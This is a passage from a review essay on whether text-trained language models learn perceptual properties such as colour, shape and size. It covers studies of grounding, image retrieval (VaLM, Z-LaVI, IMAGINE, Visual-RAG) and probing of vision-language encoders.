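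They compared models with CIELAB in two ways. First, they measured the distance between pairs of colours in CIELAB and between the vectors for the colours' names in the model, and checked whether the two sets of distances correlated. Red, for example, should be closer to orange than to green in both. Second, they fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to the CIELAB coordinates using some of the colours, then tested whether it placed the remaining colours correctly.

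Both methods showed a significant correspondence, so text alone had given these models some of the structure of human colour vision. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, and models also trained on images did no better than text-only ones.

However, rotating or mirroring the whole arrangement of colours changes none of the distances between them. A model that matches every distance may therefore, like the octopus that swapped red and green, have nothing to connect its colour words to the right colours.

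Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could supply this missing connection. They used 367 named colours, each with an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Each prompt gave the names and codes of six basic colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. The model then had to use the codes to name colours outside that region, such as navy blue. They tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and four much smaller GPT-2 models, all trained only on text.

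GPT-3 could have memorised the answers, since many web pages list colour names next to their RGB codes. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated all the colours around an axis by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that "red" was paired with the code of some other colour. The distances between colours stayed the same, so red was still near orange, but memorised codes would lead to wrong answers. In another control they assigned the names to codes at random, which also destroyed the relations between colours.

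GPT-3's first answer was right for 23% of colours with the true codes, 21% with the rotated ones and 11% with the random ones. (Patel and Pavlick's discussion gives a figure of more than 40%, but their table gives 23%.) If GPT-3 had been recalling web pages, rotating the codes should have made it much less accurate. Its accuracy fell by only two percentage points, so it must have been using relations between colours, which rotation preserves. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also reads this result as evidence against the view that such models only look up memorised text.

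This doesn't establish that the relations came from pretraining, though. The scoring accepted part of a name, so "blue" counted as right for "navy blue", and "blue" was always among the examples. A model could score points by finding the nearest example and copying its name. Copying would also work with rotated codes and fail with random ones, as GPT-3 did. Patel and Pavlick saw the same trends, at lower values, when they scored exact matches, which is some reassurance.

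Their compass test better rules out copying. The prompt showed small grids in which the position of a 1 among 0s stood for north, east or northeast, and the model had to name directions that weren't among the examples, such as south and west. GPT-3 got 30% right, 29% when the compass was rotated and 8% when the directions were random. Guessing among the eight directions would get 13%, and the GPT-2 models were at or near that rate throughout. GPT-3 must have learned the relations between directions in training, since the prompt didn't contain them.

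These results support the structural sense of "grounded". The connection to particular codes came from the examples in the prompt. Patel and Pavlick also note that their method works only for properties that can be written as text. Colours can be written as coordinates and directions can be shown on a grid, but there is no agreed set of numbers for how a trash bag crumples.

### Telling a text-only model to "see"

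Coelho Mollo and Millière note that as language models and computer vision models get larger, their vector spaces seem to become more alike. If so, a text-only model may group things much as a model trained on images does. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested whether a prompt could increase this similarity. They compared Qwen3 models, which they describe as trained only on text, with DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on pictures.

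The researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and used DINOv2 to turn each picture into a vector. The language model read only the caption, sometimes with an instruction to imagine seeing or hearing the scene, and continued the text for 128 tokens. The researchers then averaged the model's internal vectors over all layers and generated tokens to get its vector for that caption.

The two models' vectors have different lengths and meanings, so nobody can compare them directly. Wang, Isola and Cheung instead compared which items each model treats as similar. For each item i, they found the k items with the closest vectors in the language model, N(i), and the k closest in the image model, N′(i). Alignment is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common:

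alignment = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If the models share three of ten neighbours for a caption, that caption scores 0.3. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, two models with unrelated vectors would score about 0.01.

The instruction to see aligned the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, more closely with the vision model DINOv2 and less closely with a model trained on sounds. The instruction to hear did the opposite. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a Malaysian fried rice dish. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the closest captions included ones about a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in Korea. When told to see, it described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the closest captions were about other plates of food.

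The effect depended on the text the model generated. When the researchers took the vectors from a single reading of the caption, adding the instruction lowered alignment. When they had the generated text rewritten without sensory words, alignment fell sharply. Adding ten random visual words to a caption also lowered alignment, so the description has to suit the scene.

The caption didn't mention an omelette, so the model must have known something about the dish from its training text. It inferred how something looks from what kind of thing it is, which gives some support to the claim that language carries perceptual knowledge in the sense of giving right answers, as well as in the structural sense. The example is less striking as evidence about perception, because a caption writer had already identified what was in the picture, and any text about what a dish consists of will tend to group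 plates of food together. With 256 generated tokens, even the wrong instruction gave better alignment than no instruction, so part of the gain may come just from writing more about the scene.

The gain in question answering was also small. A vision-language model described the pictures in a visual benchmark, and a text-only Qwen3 model answered yes/no questions from the descriptions. Asking the Qwen3 model to imagine seeing the pictures raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%. Earlier work that Wang, Isola and Cheung cite found that language models' ratings of words match people's ratings least closely on sensory and motor features.

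### From pictures of crows to pictures of birds

If text teaches a model which things belong together, then connecting a few of its words to pictures should connect others as well. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* by joining the image encoder DINOv2 to small Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They left the encoder and the language models unchanged and trained only a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input.

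The training used yes/no questions, such as "Is there a crow in this image?", about 1,216 specific categories. In the strictest version, none of these questions mentioned a general category such as "bird" or "animal". The researchers then showed the combined model new pictures and asked about the 53 general categories.

The system did better than chance on the general categories. When the researchers replaced the language model with a copy that had random parameters, the system still learned the specific categories very well but was close to chance on the general ones. The vision model, DINOv2, had never trained on text or category labels, so the knowledge that crows are birds must have come from the language model's training.

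The researchers also trained on deliberately wrong labels. When the model learned to say "crow" for pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" for pictures of hummus, it largely lost the ability to generalise. This suggests the language model wasn't simply applying a rule that anything called a crow is a bird, since the wrong pictures wouldn't have affected such a rule. In another version the names were wrong but stayed within the category, so that "crow" went with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles, and the model did about as well as with correct labels. The combined model also did better on general categories whose members look alike, so generalising needs both the categories learned from text and some visual similarity among their members.

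This bears on Bender and Koller's thought experiment about a system that trains on English text and an unconnected pile of photos. Once Xu and colleagues connected some words to pictures, the structure learned from text extended the connection to words never paired with a picture. A text-only model may therefore need far fewer pictures than there are words. The study supports the claim that language models have perceptual knowledge in the senses of right answers and matching structure, but it is doubtful that it supports the claim in the causal sense, because Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tying words to image vectors isn't enough for that.

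The models were small, and the study covered only the relation between a category and its members. Xu and colleagues also tried to test whether a model that had learned "below" could infer "above", but their models couldn't learn the basic spatial task.

### The objection that structure isn't knowledge of objects

These results leave room to doubt that text-only models know the properties of particular objects. A model could arrange the colour words exactly as people see the colours and still classify bananas as blue, because the arrangement relates colours to one another and not to objects.

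Good evidence supports this objection. Text-only models from around 2021 represented the relations between colours roughly correctly, but Paik and colleagues found that such models named the typical colour of single-colour objects less than half the time. Blind people show a similar gap. They know that red and orange are alike and differ from blue and green, but in work that Hauptman and colleagues cite, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. Another study found the opposite pattern. Most of its blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025).

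On this view, far less has to appear in a model's training text because the model can infer many properties from what an object is or what it is for. It can predict an animal's covering and rough shape from the kind of animal it is, and guess whether a book is colourful from the book's purpose. Only arbitrary facts have to be stated, and a model that reads enough text will come across many of them. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls, but its training may have included images. Whether larger text-only models also get such facts right needs direct testing.

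If this reply is right, text should convey some properties much better than others. What people do with a trash bag implies that it is flexible, but nothing about what bananas are or what people do with them implies that they are yellow. Many of the properties in PIQA are like the trash bag's flexibility, so the colour tests may be a poor guide to how much a text-only model can learn about using everyday objects.

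Inferring an object's properties from its kind also gives only coarse knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' study, blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows. A preregistered study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), likewise found that blind people share much of sighted people's knowledge but differ in the fine details, most of all for animals. So a model may learn from text that a trash bag bends and a tin can doesn't, but not which of two similar plastic bags is stiffer.

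## The case that retrieved images can fill the gap

A model that gets only a rough idea of appearance from text could look up images when it needs them. The web holds billions of pictures, and a photograph of a banana shows its colour even if nobody wrote it down. The model must be able to find the right pictures from words and use what they show to improve its answer. Researchers have tried several designs, which differ a lot in how much extra training they need.

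### One prompt through VaLM

Wang and colleagues built VaLM, a language model that retrieves images for every word it reads, both in training and in use. Given the prompt "The color of a banana is", it retrieves images for each word.

Before the model reads any text, the images have to be indexed. Wang and colleagues drew 200 million pictures at random from LAION, an open collection of 400 million captioned web images, and ran each one through CLIP's image encoder. They stored the vectors and sorted them into about 131,000 clusters of similar pictures. A search covers only the 32 clusters nearest to the query, or roughly 49,000 pictures if the clusters are about equal in size, so it can miss a good match in another cluster.

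At each word, CLIP's text encoder turns the text since the last full stop, up to 75 tokens, into a vector that serves as the query. The search returns the four or eight vectors with the largest dot product with the query. After "The color of a", the query contains nothing about fruit, and the search may return paint charts. Once "banana" is in the query, the nearest vectors should mostly belong to pictures of bananas. Every word gets a new search and new pictures, including words like "of" that no picture can illustrate.

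VaLM has twelve layers. In each of them, a word's vector takes in information from the words before it through attention, a weighted average in which better-matching words count for more. The first ten layers do this with text alone. In the eleventh, the fusion layer, a word attends to the text and to its own pictures at the same time. The layer compares the word's query vector q with a key vector k for each word so far and each picture, and then averages their value vectors v:

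e = (q · k) / √d

a = exp(e) / (Σ exp(e) over words + Σ exp(e) over pictures)

new vector = Σ a v over words + Σ a v over pictures

Here d is the dimension of the vectors. The same matrices produce the keys and values for words and pictures, apart from a small offset that the model learns for pictures. Words and pictures share one softmax, so their weights add up to 1, and any weight on the pictures reduces the total weight on the words.

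In an invented example, the model has reached "is" and is about to predict the colour. Suppose the score e is 2 for "banana", 1 for "color" and 0 for each of the other four words. Three pictures of bananas score 1.5 each, and a picture of a cartoon monkey scores 0. The exponentials are 7.39 for "banana", 2.72 for "color", 1 for each of the other words, 4.48 for each banana picture and 1 for the monkey, and they add up to 28.6. "Banana" gets a weight of 7.39/28.6 = 0.26, each banana picture gets 0.16 and the monkey gets 0.04. The four pictures together get about half the weight. If they had all scored −2, their combined weight would have been only 0.04, and the layer would have worked almost as if it had no pictures. The real layer makes this calculation twelve times in parallel with different matrices. One more layer follows, and then the model gives each possible next word a probability.

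VaLM learns to use the pictures only by being trained to predict the next word. Training adjusts every layer but leaves CLIP unchanged. If pictures of red cars often come up just before the word "red", the model can learn which features of CLIP's vectors go with which colour words. This is probably the best reason to expect retrieval to get round reporting bias. Writers seldom mention that bananas are yellow, but they often mention the colours of things like shirts and cars, as Paik and colleagues found in Google Books. A model that has learned from shirts and cars which features go with "yellow" can apply that to a picture of a banana.

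Wang and colleagues trained VaLM, which has 124 million parameters, on 15% of the English part of CC-100, a collection of web text with about 55 billion tokens. For comparison, they also trained a text-only GPT-2 of the same size from scratch on the same text, with the same settings. Retrieval roughly doubles VaLM's running time.

### What VaLM gained, and on which tests

All the results below are zero-shot.

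| Test | Options | Text-only GPT-2 | VaLM, 4 pictures | VaLM, 8 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemoryColor (109 objects) | 11 | 44.1% | 54.0% | 58.6% |
| ColorTerms | 11 | 39.1% | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| ObjectShape (140 objects) | 12 | 51.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| RelativeSize (486 pairs) | 2 | 47.2% | 85.0% | 62.4% |
| PIQA | 2 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

The colour and shape lists are short. On MemoryColor, VaLM gets about 11 more objects right than the text-only model with four pictures and about 16 more with eight. But both versions beat the text-only model by at least eight points on all three lists, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. When Wang and colleagues switched retrieval off or supplied random pictures, the colour scores fell to about the text-only level or below.

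Retrieved images helped most on size questions, but this gain was also the least stable. A search for "Is a sofa larger than a cat?" contains both names, so it may well turn up a picture of a cat on a sofa, which would settle the question. VaLM scored 86.7% with one picture per word and about the same with four, but only 62.4% with eight. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant pictures among the extra results. That may be right, but using eight pictures also raised the MemoryColor score by almost five points. The size test is yes/no, so a small change in how readily the model answers "yes" could also flip many answers at once.

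PIQA is the only one of these tests that involves flexibility, or curvature in the sense of the taco shell. (ObjectShape asks for the name of an outline, such as oval or star.) Pictures also helped least on PIQA, raising accuracy by about two percentage points. For the pillow item, a query that mentions a trash bag would probably return bags full of rubbish, and one that mentions a pillow would probably return pillows, so neither would show anyone blowing up a bag.

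Even the two-point gain on PIQA may come from better word prediction rather than new knowledge about objects. Under likelihood scoring, any improvement in predicting words can raise the score, and VaLM was slightly better than its text-only counterpart at predicting ordinary text. With four pictures, it also gained 7.5 points on MPQA, a test of whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, where appearance should matter much less than on PIQA.

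Wang and colleagues also compared VaLM with older models that had trained on images but didn't retrieve any. VisualBERT scored 26.7% on MemoryColor and Oscar 20.3%, and the researchers conclude that such models can't use what they learned from images when no picture is present. But plain BERT, which never trained on images, scored only 24.3%, so the cause may be the type of model, since all three learn by filling in blanks and may do badly at completing a sentence. Among text-only models, OPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 19.2% on shapes, while GPT-2, a tenth of its size, scored 51.1%. Because these scores depend so much on things other than knowledge, only the matched pair is good evidence.

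A larger VaLM, with 355 million parameters and eight retrieved images, did better on every property test, reaching 65.8% on MemoryColor and 70.0% on ObjectShape. Wang and colleagues give no text-only score at that size, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from having more parameters to learn from text.

### Z-LaVI, which trains nothing

In *Z-LaVI*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried to get the benefit of pictures using existing models. They left the language model unchanged, had CLIP answer the same question from pictures, and combined the two sets of answers.

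For a multiple-choice question x, the system collects pictures of each option y. Bing's image search supplies up to 100, and DALL·E-mini, a program that draws a picture from a description, makes another 100. CLIP keeps the ten that best fit the option's text. The picture score is the average similarity between the question and those K = 10 pictures:

S_V(x, y) = (1/K) Σ cos(text vector of x, vector of picture k of y)

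For language models that predict the next word, the text score is the reciprocal of the average loss on the answer's tokens, so more probable wording scores higher. A softmax over the options turns each set of scores into probabilities, p_V from pictures and p_L from text, and the system blends them:

p(y) = (1 − w) p_L(y) + w p_V(y)

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−P_V / P_L))

P_V and P_L are the numbers of parameters in CLIP and in the language model. CLIP has 150 million. For a language model with 110 million, the ratio P_V/P_L is 1.36, exp(−1.36) is 0.256, and w is 1/1.256 = 0.80. For one with 30 billion, the ratio is 0.005 and w is 0.501. Yang and colleagues wanted larger language models to rely less on pictures because they presumably know more. But the ratio is always above zero, so w never falls below one half.

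As the formulas stand, a language model that clearly favors one option can override the pictures even at equal weight, because CLIP's similarities for different options are often close together. In an invented example, the question is which animal carries its home on its back, and the options are "snail" and "slug". CLIP gives the snail pictures a similarity of 0.27 and the slug pictures 0.23, so p_V for "snail" is 0.510. The language model wrongly favors "slug", with a loss of 2.0 against 2.5 for "snail". The reciprocals are 0.5 and 0.4, so p_L for "snail" is 0.475. With w = 0.80, the blend gives "snail" 0.503 and the system answers correctly. With w = 0.50, it gives "snail" 0.492 and the system answers "slug".

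These are the results for a small and a large text-only model. The first four rows cover school and college science questions. The last three cover questions from the ViComTe dataset about an object's typical colour, shape or material.

| Test | GPT-Neo 1.3B | with pictures | OPT 30B | with pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QASC | 29.3% | 37.4% | 39.7% | 42.1% |
| SciQ | 57.5% | 60.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
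| ARC-Easy | 46.3% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 59.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.4% | 26.1% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Colour | 31.7% | 48.4% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| Shape | 52.9% | 64.3% | 60.0% | 72.1% |
| Material | 34.5% | 41.2% | 44.7% | 47.5% |

The larger model gained only one to two and a half points on the first three science tests, but it still gained more than ten on colour and shape. The picture half alone got 39.4% on colour and 32.1% on shape, worse than OPT, yet the blend beat both, which can happen only if the two halves make different mistakes.

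Blending any two different models often helps, so Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the image-based model with SimCSE, a text-only model that compares sentences. The gains were smaller on every dataset they tested this way. SimCSE was weaker than the image-based model on most of those datasets, though, so the test somewhat favours pictures. In a cleaner check, they removed the pictures and had CLIP compare the question with the options as text. Its accuracy fell from 32.7% to 26.8% on QASC and from 49.5% to 41.1% on SciQ, so the pictures added something beyond what CLIP had learned from captions.

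None of the eight language models tested improved on ARC-Challenge, and seven got slightly worse. The set has only 299 questions, and OPT's drop amounts to two of them, so it is safer to say that pictures didn't help than that they did harm. ARC-Challenge's creators chose questions that simple lookup and word association can't answer. CLIP measures only how well a picture and a text match, so it can't work through several steps, and Yang and colleagues show it failing on a question that contains a negation. Some PIQA items may be out of reach for the same reason. For example, pictures of a straw and a strawberry don't show from which end to push out the stem.

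Pictures also work poorly for meanings that are hard to depict. Yang and colleagues combined pictures with a sentence model called SBERT and tested it on telling apart the meanings of 20 nouns. Results improved for 16 of them and got worse for "pound", "chair", "digit" and "club". All four have an abstract sense, such as the pound as a currency or unit of mass.

Image searches can return atypical examples, since people post pictures of things like green tomatoes and blue roses partly because they are unusual. For colour, the picture half did better with generated images alone (38.5%) than with searched images alone (35.7%), and Yang and colleagues noticed that the generated images showed more typical colours. For shape, searched images did better (49.3% against 31.3%). Search also works poorly for long inputs, because few photographs match a whole sentence. In one set of 1,789 descriptions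 of emergencies, searches returned more than ten pictures for only 328.

### No tuning on the task is not the same as no training with images

VaLM and Z-LaVI are both zero-shot, but only VaLM's language model was trained with images. VaLM learned all its parameters with images present, over 500,000 training steps. If it answers that a banana is "yellow", it may be using the pictures it has just retrieved or something it learned from pictures during training. Z-LaVI's language models saw no images in training, although SBERT had trained on some image captions along with other text. Any perceptual knowledge Z-LaVI adds must therefore come from its image component at the time of use.

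That makes Z-LaVI the better test of whether retrieved pictures can supply what a text-only model lacks. But the system as a whole is not text-only, because CLIP and the drawing program were both trained on captioned images. Some part of the system always has to be trained to connect words to pictures, and Z-LaVI shows only that this part need not be the language model.

### Training a small connector

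Another group of methods keeps the language model fixed, or nearly so, and trains a small part that feeds it pictures. An earlier method, described in *Retrieve, Caption, Generate* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2022), converted the pictures into words instead. Feng, Lu and colleagues used CommonGen, a task that gives a model a few words, such as "ski, mountain, skier", and asks for a sentence about an everyday scene that uses them all. They found pictures of suitable scenes, captioned them with another program and passed the captions to the language model. They report noticeably better sentences.

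Cui, Bi and colleagues (2024) object in *MORE* that captions can be wrong or leave out what matters. When they ran the captioning method with ordinary web images from Bing, the language model did slightly worse than it did without the method. They also point out that CommonGen's sentences came from image and video captions, so earlier methods that searched those same caption collections may have been retrieving the answers.

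MORE searches Bing for pictures and text and leaves the language model unchanged. An existing encoder turns each picture or passage into a series of vectors. A small network, the integrator, uses the given words to pick out what is relevant and condenses it into 32 vectors. These go in front of the language model's input as if they were extra words.

When such a network is trained, the language model may ignore it, because the given words are usually enough to write some sentence. Cui and colleagues therefore hide the words from the language model, always at the start of training and then less and less often over 2,000 steps, so that it has to depend on the retrieved material. In 30% of the cases where the words are hidden, they swap in material from a different example and train the model to write nothing, which teaches it that some search results are useless.

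Their main measure is SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a sentence with those in human-written ones. A T5 model scored 30.95 without retrieval, 31.57 with text, 31.63 with pictures and 31.94 with both. A larger T5 went from 31.62 to 32.00 with text and 32.31 with pictures. Cui and colleagues conclude that pictures help more than text, but the differences between the two are only 0.06 and 0.31 points, and retrieval of any kind adds less than one point. With only irrelevant results, the smaller model scored 30.85, about the same as without retrieval. This robustness is useful when search results vary in quality, but GPT-4 lacked it. Its score on a sample of 500 items fell from 30.53 to 26.20 when it was given one picture and one passage directly.

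MORE isn't zero-shot, because its integrator was trained on CommonGen's 32,651 training examples. CommonGen also barely tests knowledge of perceptual properties, since a model can write a sensible sentence about a skier on a mountain without knowing how stiff a ski is.

Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, come closer to the question of physical properties because they test on PIQA. They start with a PIQA question about buttering toast that a text-based model got wrong, apparently because it did not account for butter usually being too solid to dip bread into. Their system, IMAGINE, draws a picture from the question or retrieves one. An earlier version, in *Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning over Machine Imagination* (2024), only drew pictures.

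IMAGINE adds two small sets of trainable parameters, called adapters, to a fixed language model. One improves ordinary likelihood scoring. The other helps the model judge how well each answer fits the picture, by giving more weight to the parts of the picture that match the answer and then taking a cosine similarity. As in Z-LaVI, a weighted average combines the two results. Park and colleagues trained the adapters on up to 849,000 question-and-answer pairs with pictures, which they built from other datasets, so the system hasn't seen examples of the test tasks. But the method isn't quite zero-shot, because they report results with the best weighting for each task, and finding that weighting requires labelled answers.

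On PIQA the pictures made little difference. With RoBERTa, the score was 71.3% from text alone and 72.3% with generated pictures. Park and colleagues got 72.1% by blending two text-only versions that differed only in their random starting points, so most of the one-point gain comes from blending and perhaps 0.2 points from the picture. By their count, the picture led to a right answer 3.4% of the time and a wrong one 2.7% of the time. Longer questions tended to produce unrealistic pictures, which misled the model.

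DeBERTa, a newer text-only model of similar size, reached 81.4% on PIQA with generated pictures and 81.3% with retrieved ones. Retrieval was faster, taking under a second per question against about 21 seconds for generating pictures. DeBERTa scores only 44.8% on PIQA with no extra training, and nearly all of the improvement comes from training on questions. A version trained on the same kind of questions without pictures got 78.6%, and IMAGINE got 79.0% at the stage where its training drew on the same source. Later stages added both more questions and more pictures, so their effects are hard to separate. With GPT-2, IMAGINE scored 58.9%, ten points below GPT-2 with no extra training. Mistral 7B, a larger text-only model from 2023, got 83.0% in the same comparison without any pictures.

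The four systems ask for different kinds of training:

| | Did the language model train with pictures? | Did any part train on the test's own task? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VaLM | Yes, from scratch | No |
| Z-LaVI | No | No |
| MORE | No, only the integrator did | Yes, on CommonGen |
| IMAGINE | Only the small adapters did | No, but the blending weight varies by task |

### Questions whose answers are not in the text

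Retrieved images should help most when nobody has written the answer down. A banana's colour is a poor example, because a large enough collection of text will state it somewhere. *Visual-RAG* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tests models on cases where text is likely to fall short. Its 400 text-only questions ask about fine details of plants, animals and fungi, such as the colour of the stamens of *Chamaecrista nictitans*, a wild flowering plant. The researchers chose species with short Wikipedia descriptions and told the model that drafted the questions to avoid anything those descriptions covered. Each question comes with 200 to 300 photographs of the right species. Students checked which photographs show the answer and kept a question only if fewer than a fifth did.

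The models were vision-language models from 2024, and GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale that runs to 100.

| Model | No photo | One photo that shows the answer | 20 retrieved photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 26.2 | 38.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 37.7 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8 | 18.6 | 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4 | 32.2 | 42.2 |

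The open-weight models Qwen2-VL and InternVL gained 11 and 12 points from one photo that showed the feature in question. A photo of the same species that didn't show the feature raised Qwen2-VL's score only from 32.0 to 33.3, so the gain came mainly from the visible feature. Retrieved Wikipedia passages lowered the scores of all five open-weight models that Wu and colleagues tested, even though the search found the right article 97% of the time. For facts like these, pictures can supply something that Wikipedia's text doesn't contain, without tuning the models on the task.

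The commercial models did worse with a single good photo than with none. Wu and colleagues suggest that they became cautious and declined to answer. GPT-4o declined 15.8% of the questions, which would account for much of its drop, but Gemini declined only 7.4%, too few to explain its 24-point drop. With 20 photos to compare, Gemini scored 10 points higher than it had without photos, while GPT-4o and Claude scored about the same as they had without them.

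Finding the right picture was a large part of the difficulty. Even when the search was limited to photos of the right species, CLIP's top result showed the answer for only 26% of the questions, and none of the top 20 results showed it for 27%. CLIP was trained on captioned images, and captions rarely mention stamens, so reporting bias affects the search as well as the language model. VaLM and the retrieval version of IMAGINE also rely on CLIP to find images.

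*VisRet* (2025) tries to get round this by searching with generated pictures instead of words. A language model first turns the question into a description of a useful image. An image generator draws several pictures from the description, and the method searches for real photos that resemble each one. It then merges the results, favouring photos that rank high in several searches. A generated picture can help even if some of its details are wrong. For example, a close-up of a flower with its stamens visible can bring back real close-ups even when the stamens are the wrong colour.

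Newer systems can also work without retrieving or drawing an image. In *AVTR* (2026), a model that takes both text and images reasons with added vectors that stand for a mental picture, and never turns them into an image. This takes 0.6 seconds longer per question. When the model could choose between visual and verbal reasoning for each question, its average over 16 benchmarks rose by 4.5 points. The gains may not carry over from one model to another. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) compares the same models with and without pictures they have generated, and its two models that both understand and draw images improved on different tasks.

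## The case that vision has to enter during training

Retrieval gives a model pictures when it answers a question. Another approach is to train the model on pictures together with text. People who favour this expect the model to retain what it learned from the pictures and use it to answer text-only questions.

CLIP's training shows how this could work. The text encoder learns to give "a banana on a plate" a vector close to those of photographs of bananas on plates, and most of those bananas are yellow, even if the captions don't mention the colour. Over many such pairs, the vector for "banana" should move closer to those of pictures of yellow things, so the model can learn a colour that hardly anybody writes down. It then doesn't need a search that might return the wrong pictures, and a few photographs of green bananas have little effect among thousands of yellow ones.

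### Stroop probing

*Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) tested whether knowledge learned from pictures remains usable without them. It compared the text encoders of three vision-language models (CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP) with nine encoders trained only on text, including several versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

Three of their tasks depend on appearance. One is to rate how concrete 14,562 nouns are, where "bench" should score high and "story" low. Another is to name the typical colour of an object, with one list of 52 general words and another of 15 fruits and vegetables. The third is to choose a circle, a rectangle or a triangle as the shape of 109 things, such as a corn chip. The other three tasks, which have little to do with appearance, are to complete questions that compare places, fill in a missing word in a sentence from a children's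 book, and decide from one sentence whether a film review is positive.

BERT can do most of these tasks directly by filling in blanks, but CLIP's text encoder can't because it only outputs a vector. Alper and colleagues therefore invented Stroop probing. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the ink colour of a word when the word spells a different colour. They reasoned that a word that clashes with its context would similarly change the vector of the whole text more than a word that fits.

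To find the colour of a banana, the researchers first encode "A picture of a ___ banana" with a fixed placeholder in the gap. They then replace the placeholder with each colour, encode the sentence again, and choose the colour that gives the highest cosine similarity between the two vectors. In an invented example, "yellow" might score 0.97, "green" 0.95 and "blue" 0.90. If the encoder's vector for "banana" already reflects that bananas are yellow, adding "yellow" should change the sentence's vector very little. For concreteness, they put each noun into a sentence such as "I see the ___" and correlate the similarity score with people's ratings.

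They used blank-filling for BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller versions, and Stroop probing for the rest. They tried several wordings and reported each model's best result.

| Task | Chance | Best text-only encoder | CLIP | OpenCLIP | FLAVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concreteness (correlation) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Colour, general words | 11% | 49.0% | 84.3% | 94.1% | 88.2% |
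| Colour, fruits and vegetables | 11% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Shape | 33% | 58.7% | 79.8% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Places | 0.5% | 23.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Missing verb | 10% | 91.4% | 13.4% | 21.1% | 11.6% |
| Film reviews | 50% | 70.3% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 51.9% |

The encoders trained with images did much better than the text-only encoders on every visual task and worse on every other task. Size doesn't explain the visual results, because CLIP's text encoder has 63 million parameters and the largest BERT has 340 million. Wording doesn't explain them either. Averaged over all wordings, CLIP got 67% of the general colours right, against 26% for the smaller BERT.

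CLIP's losses on the non-visual tasks are much weaker evidence, because they depend on the test method. When Alper and colleagues used Stroop probing on BERT, its score at filling in missing verbs fell from 89.8% to 4.8%. BERT clearly hadn't lost its knowledge of English verbs, so CLIP's 13.4% doesn't show that CLIP lacks it. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained the same simple classifier on each encoder's output to tell whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CLIP scored 0.70, well above chance but behind the text-only encoders, which scored 0.75 to 0.79.

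The same caution applies to some of the text-only scores on visual tasks. All three versions of RoBERTa got exactly 43.1% on shape, and the score hardly changed with different wordings. That would happen if they gave the same shape for every object, so the score may be poor evidence of what RoBERTa learned about shapes.

### Colour words in the captions

CLIP-type models are also trained on different text from BERT. If caption writers name typical colours more often than other writers do, a model could learn the colours from the captions without using the pictures. Alper and colleagues checked this on LAION, the source of OpenCLIP's training data. In 2.33 billion English captions, they found the colour word that most often came directly before each noun on their colour lists.

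The captions contain the same bias as other text. "Green" is the most common colour before "banana", and "black" is the most common before "cherry" and "swan". The most frequent colour was right for 54.9% of the general words and 71.4% of the fruits and vegetables. OpenCLIP got 94.1% and 80.0%, so it can't simply have repeated the most frequent pairing.

The 39-point gap on the general words is far too large to be chance, but the gap on fruits and vegetables amounts to only about one item. Like the Google Books counts, this count misses colour words that aren't right next to the noun. It rules out the simplest explanation from text, but finding out what a model would learn from the same captions without the pictures requires training one.

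### Captions without the pictures

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) trained one in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*. They also built the ViComTe dataset, which takes typical colours, shapes and materials from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs whose objects people have labelled. ViComTe's colours had a correlation of 64 (out of 100) with the human judgements in CoDa, compared with 33 for colours mined from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia data listed penguins as blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article.

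They mainly compare BERT with Oscar, a vision-language model with the same architecture. They tested both with ordinary prompts and after prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the prompt's vectors on examples of the task. The table shows how often each model's first choice was right.

| | BERT, ordinary prompts | Oscar, ordinary prompts | BERT, tuned prompts | Oscar, tuned prompts |
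| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 11.7% | 24.0% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| Shape | 6.7% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Material | 30.0% | 43.3% | 45.2% | 66.2% |

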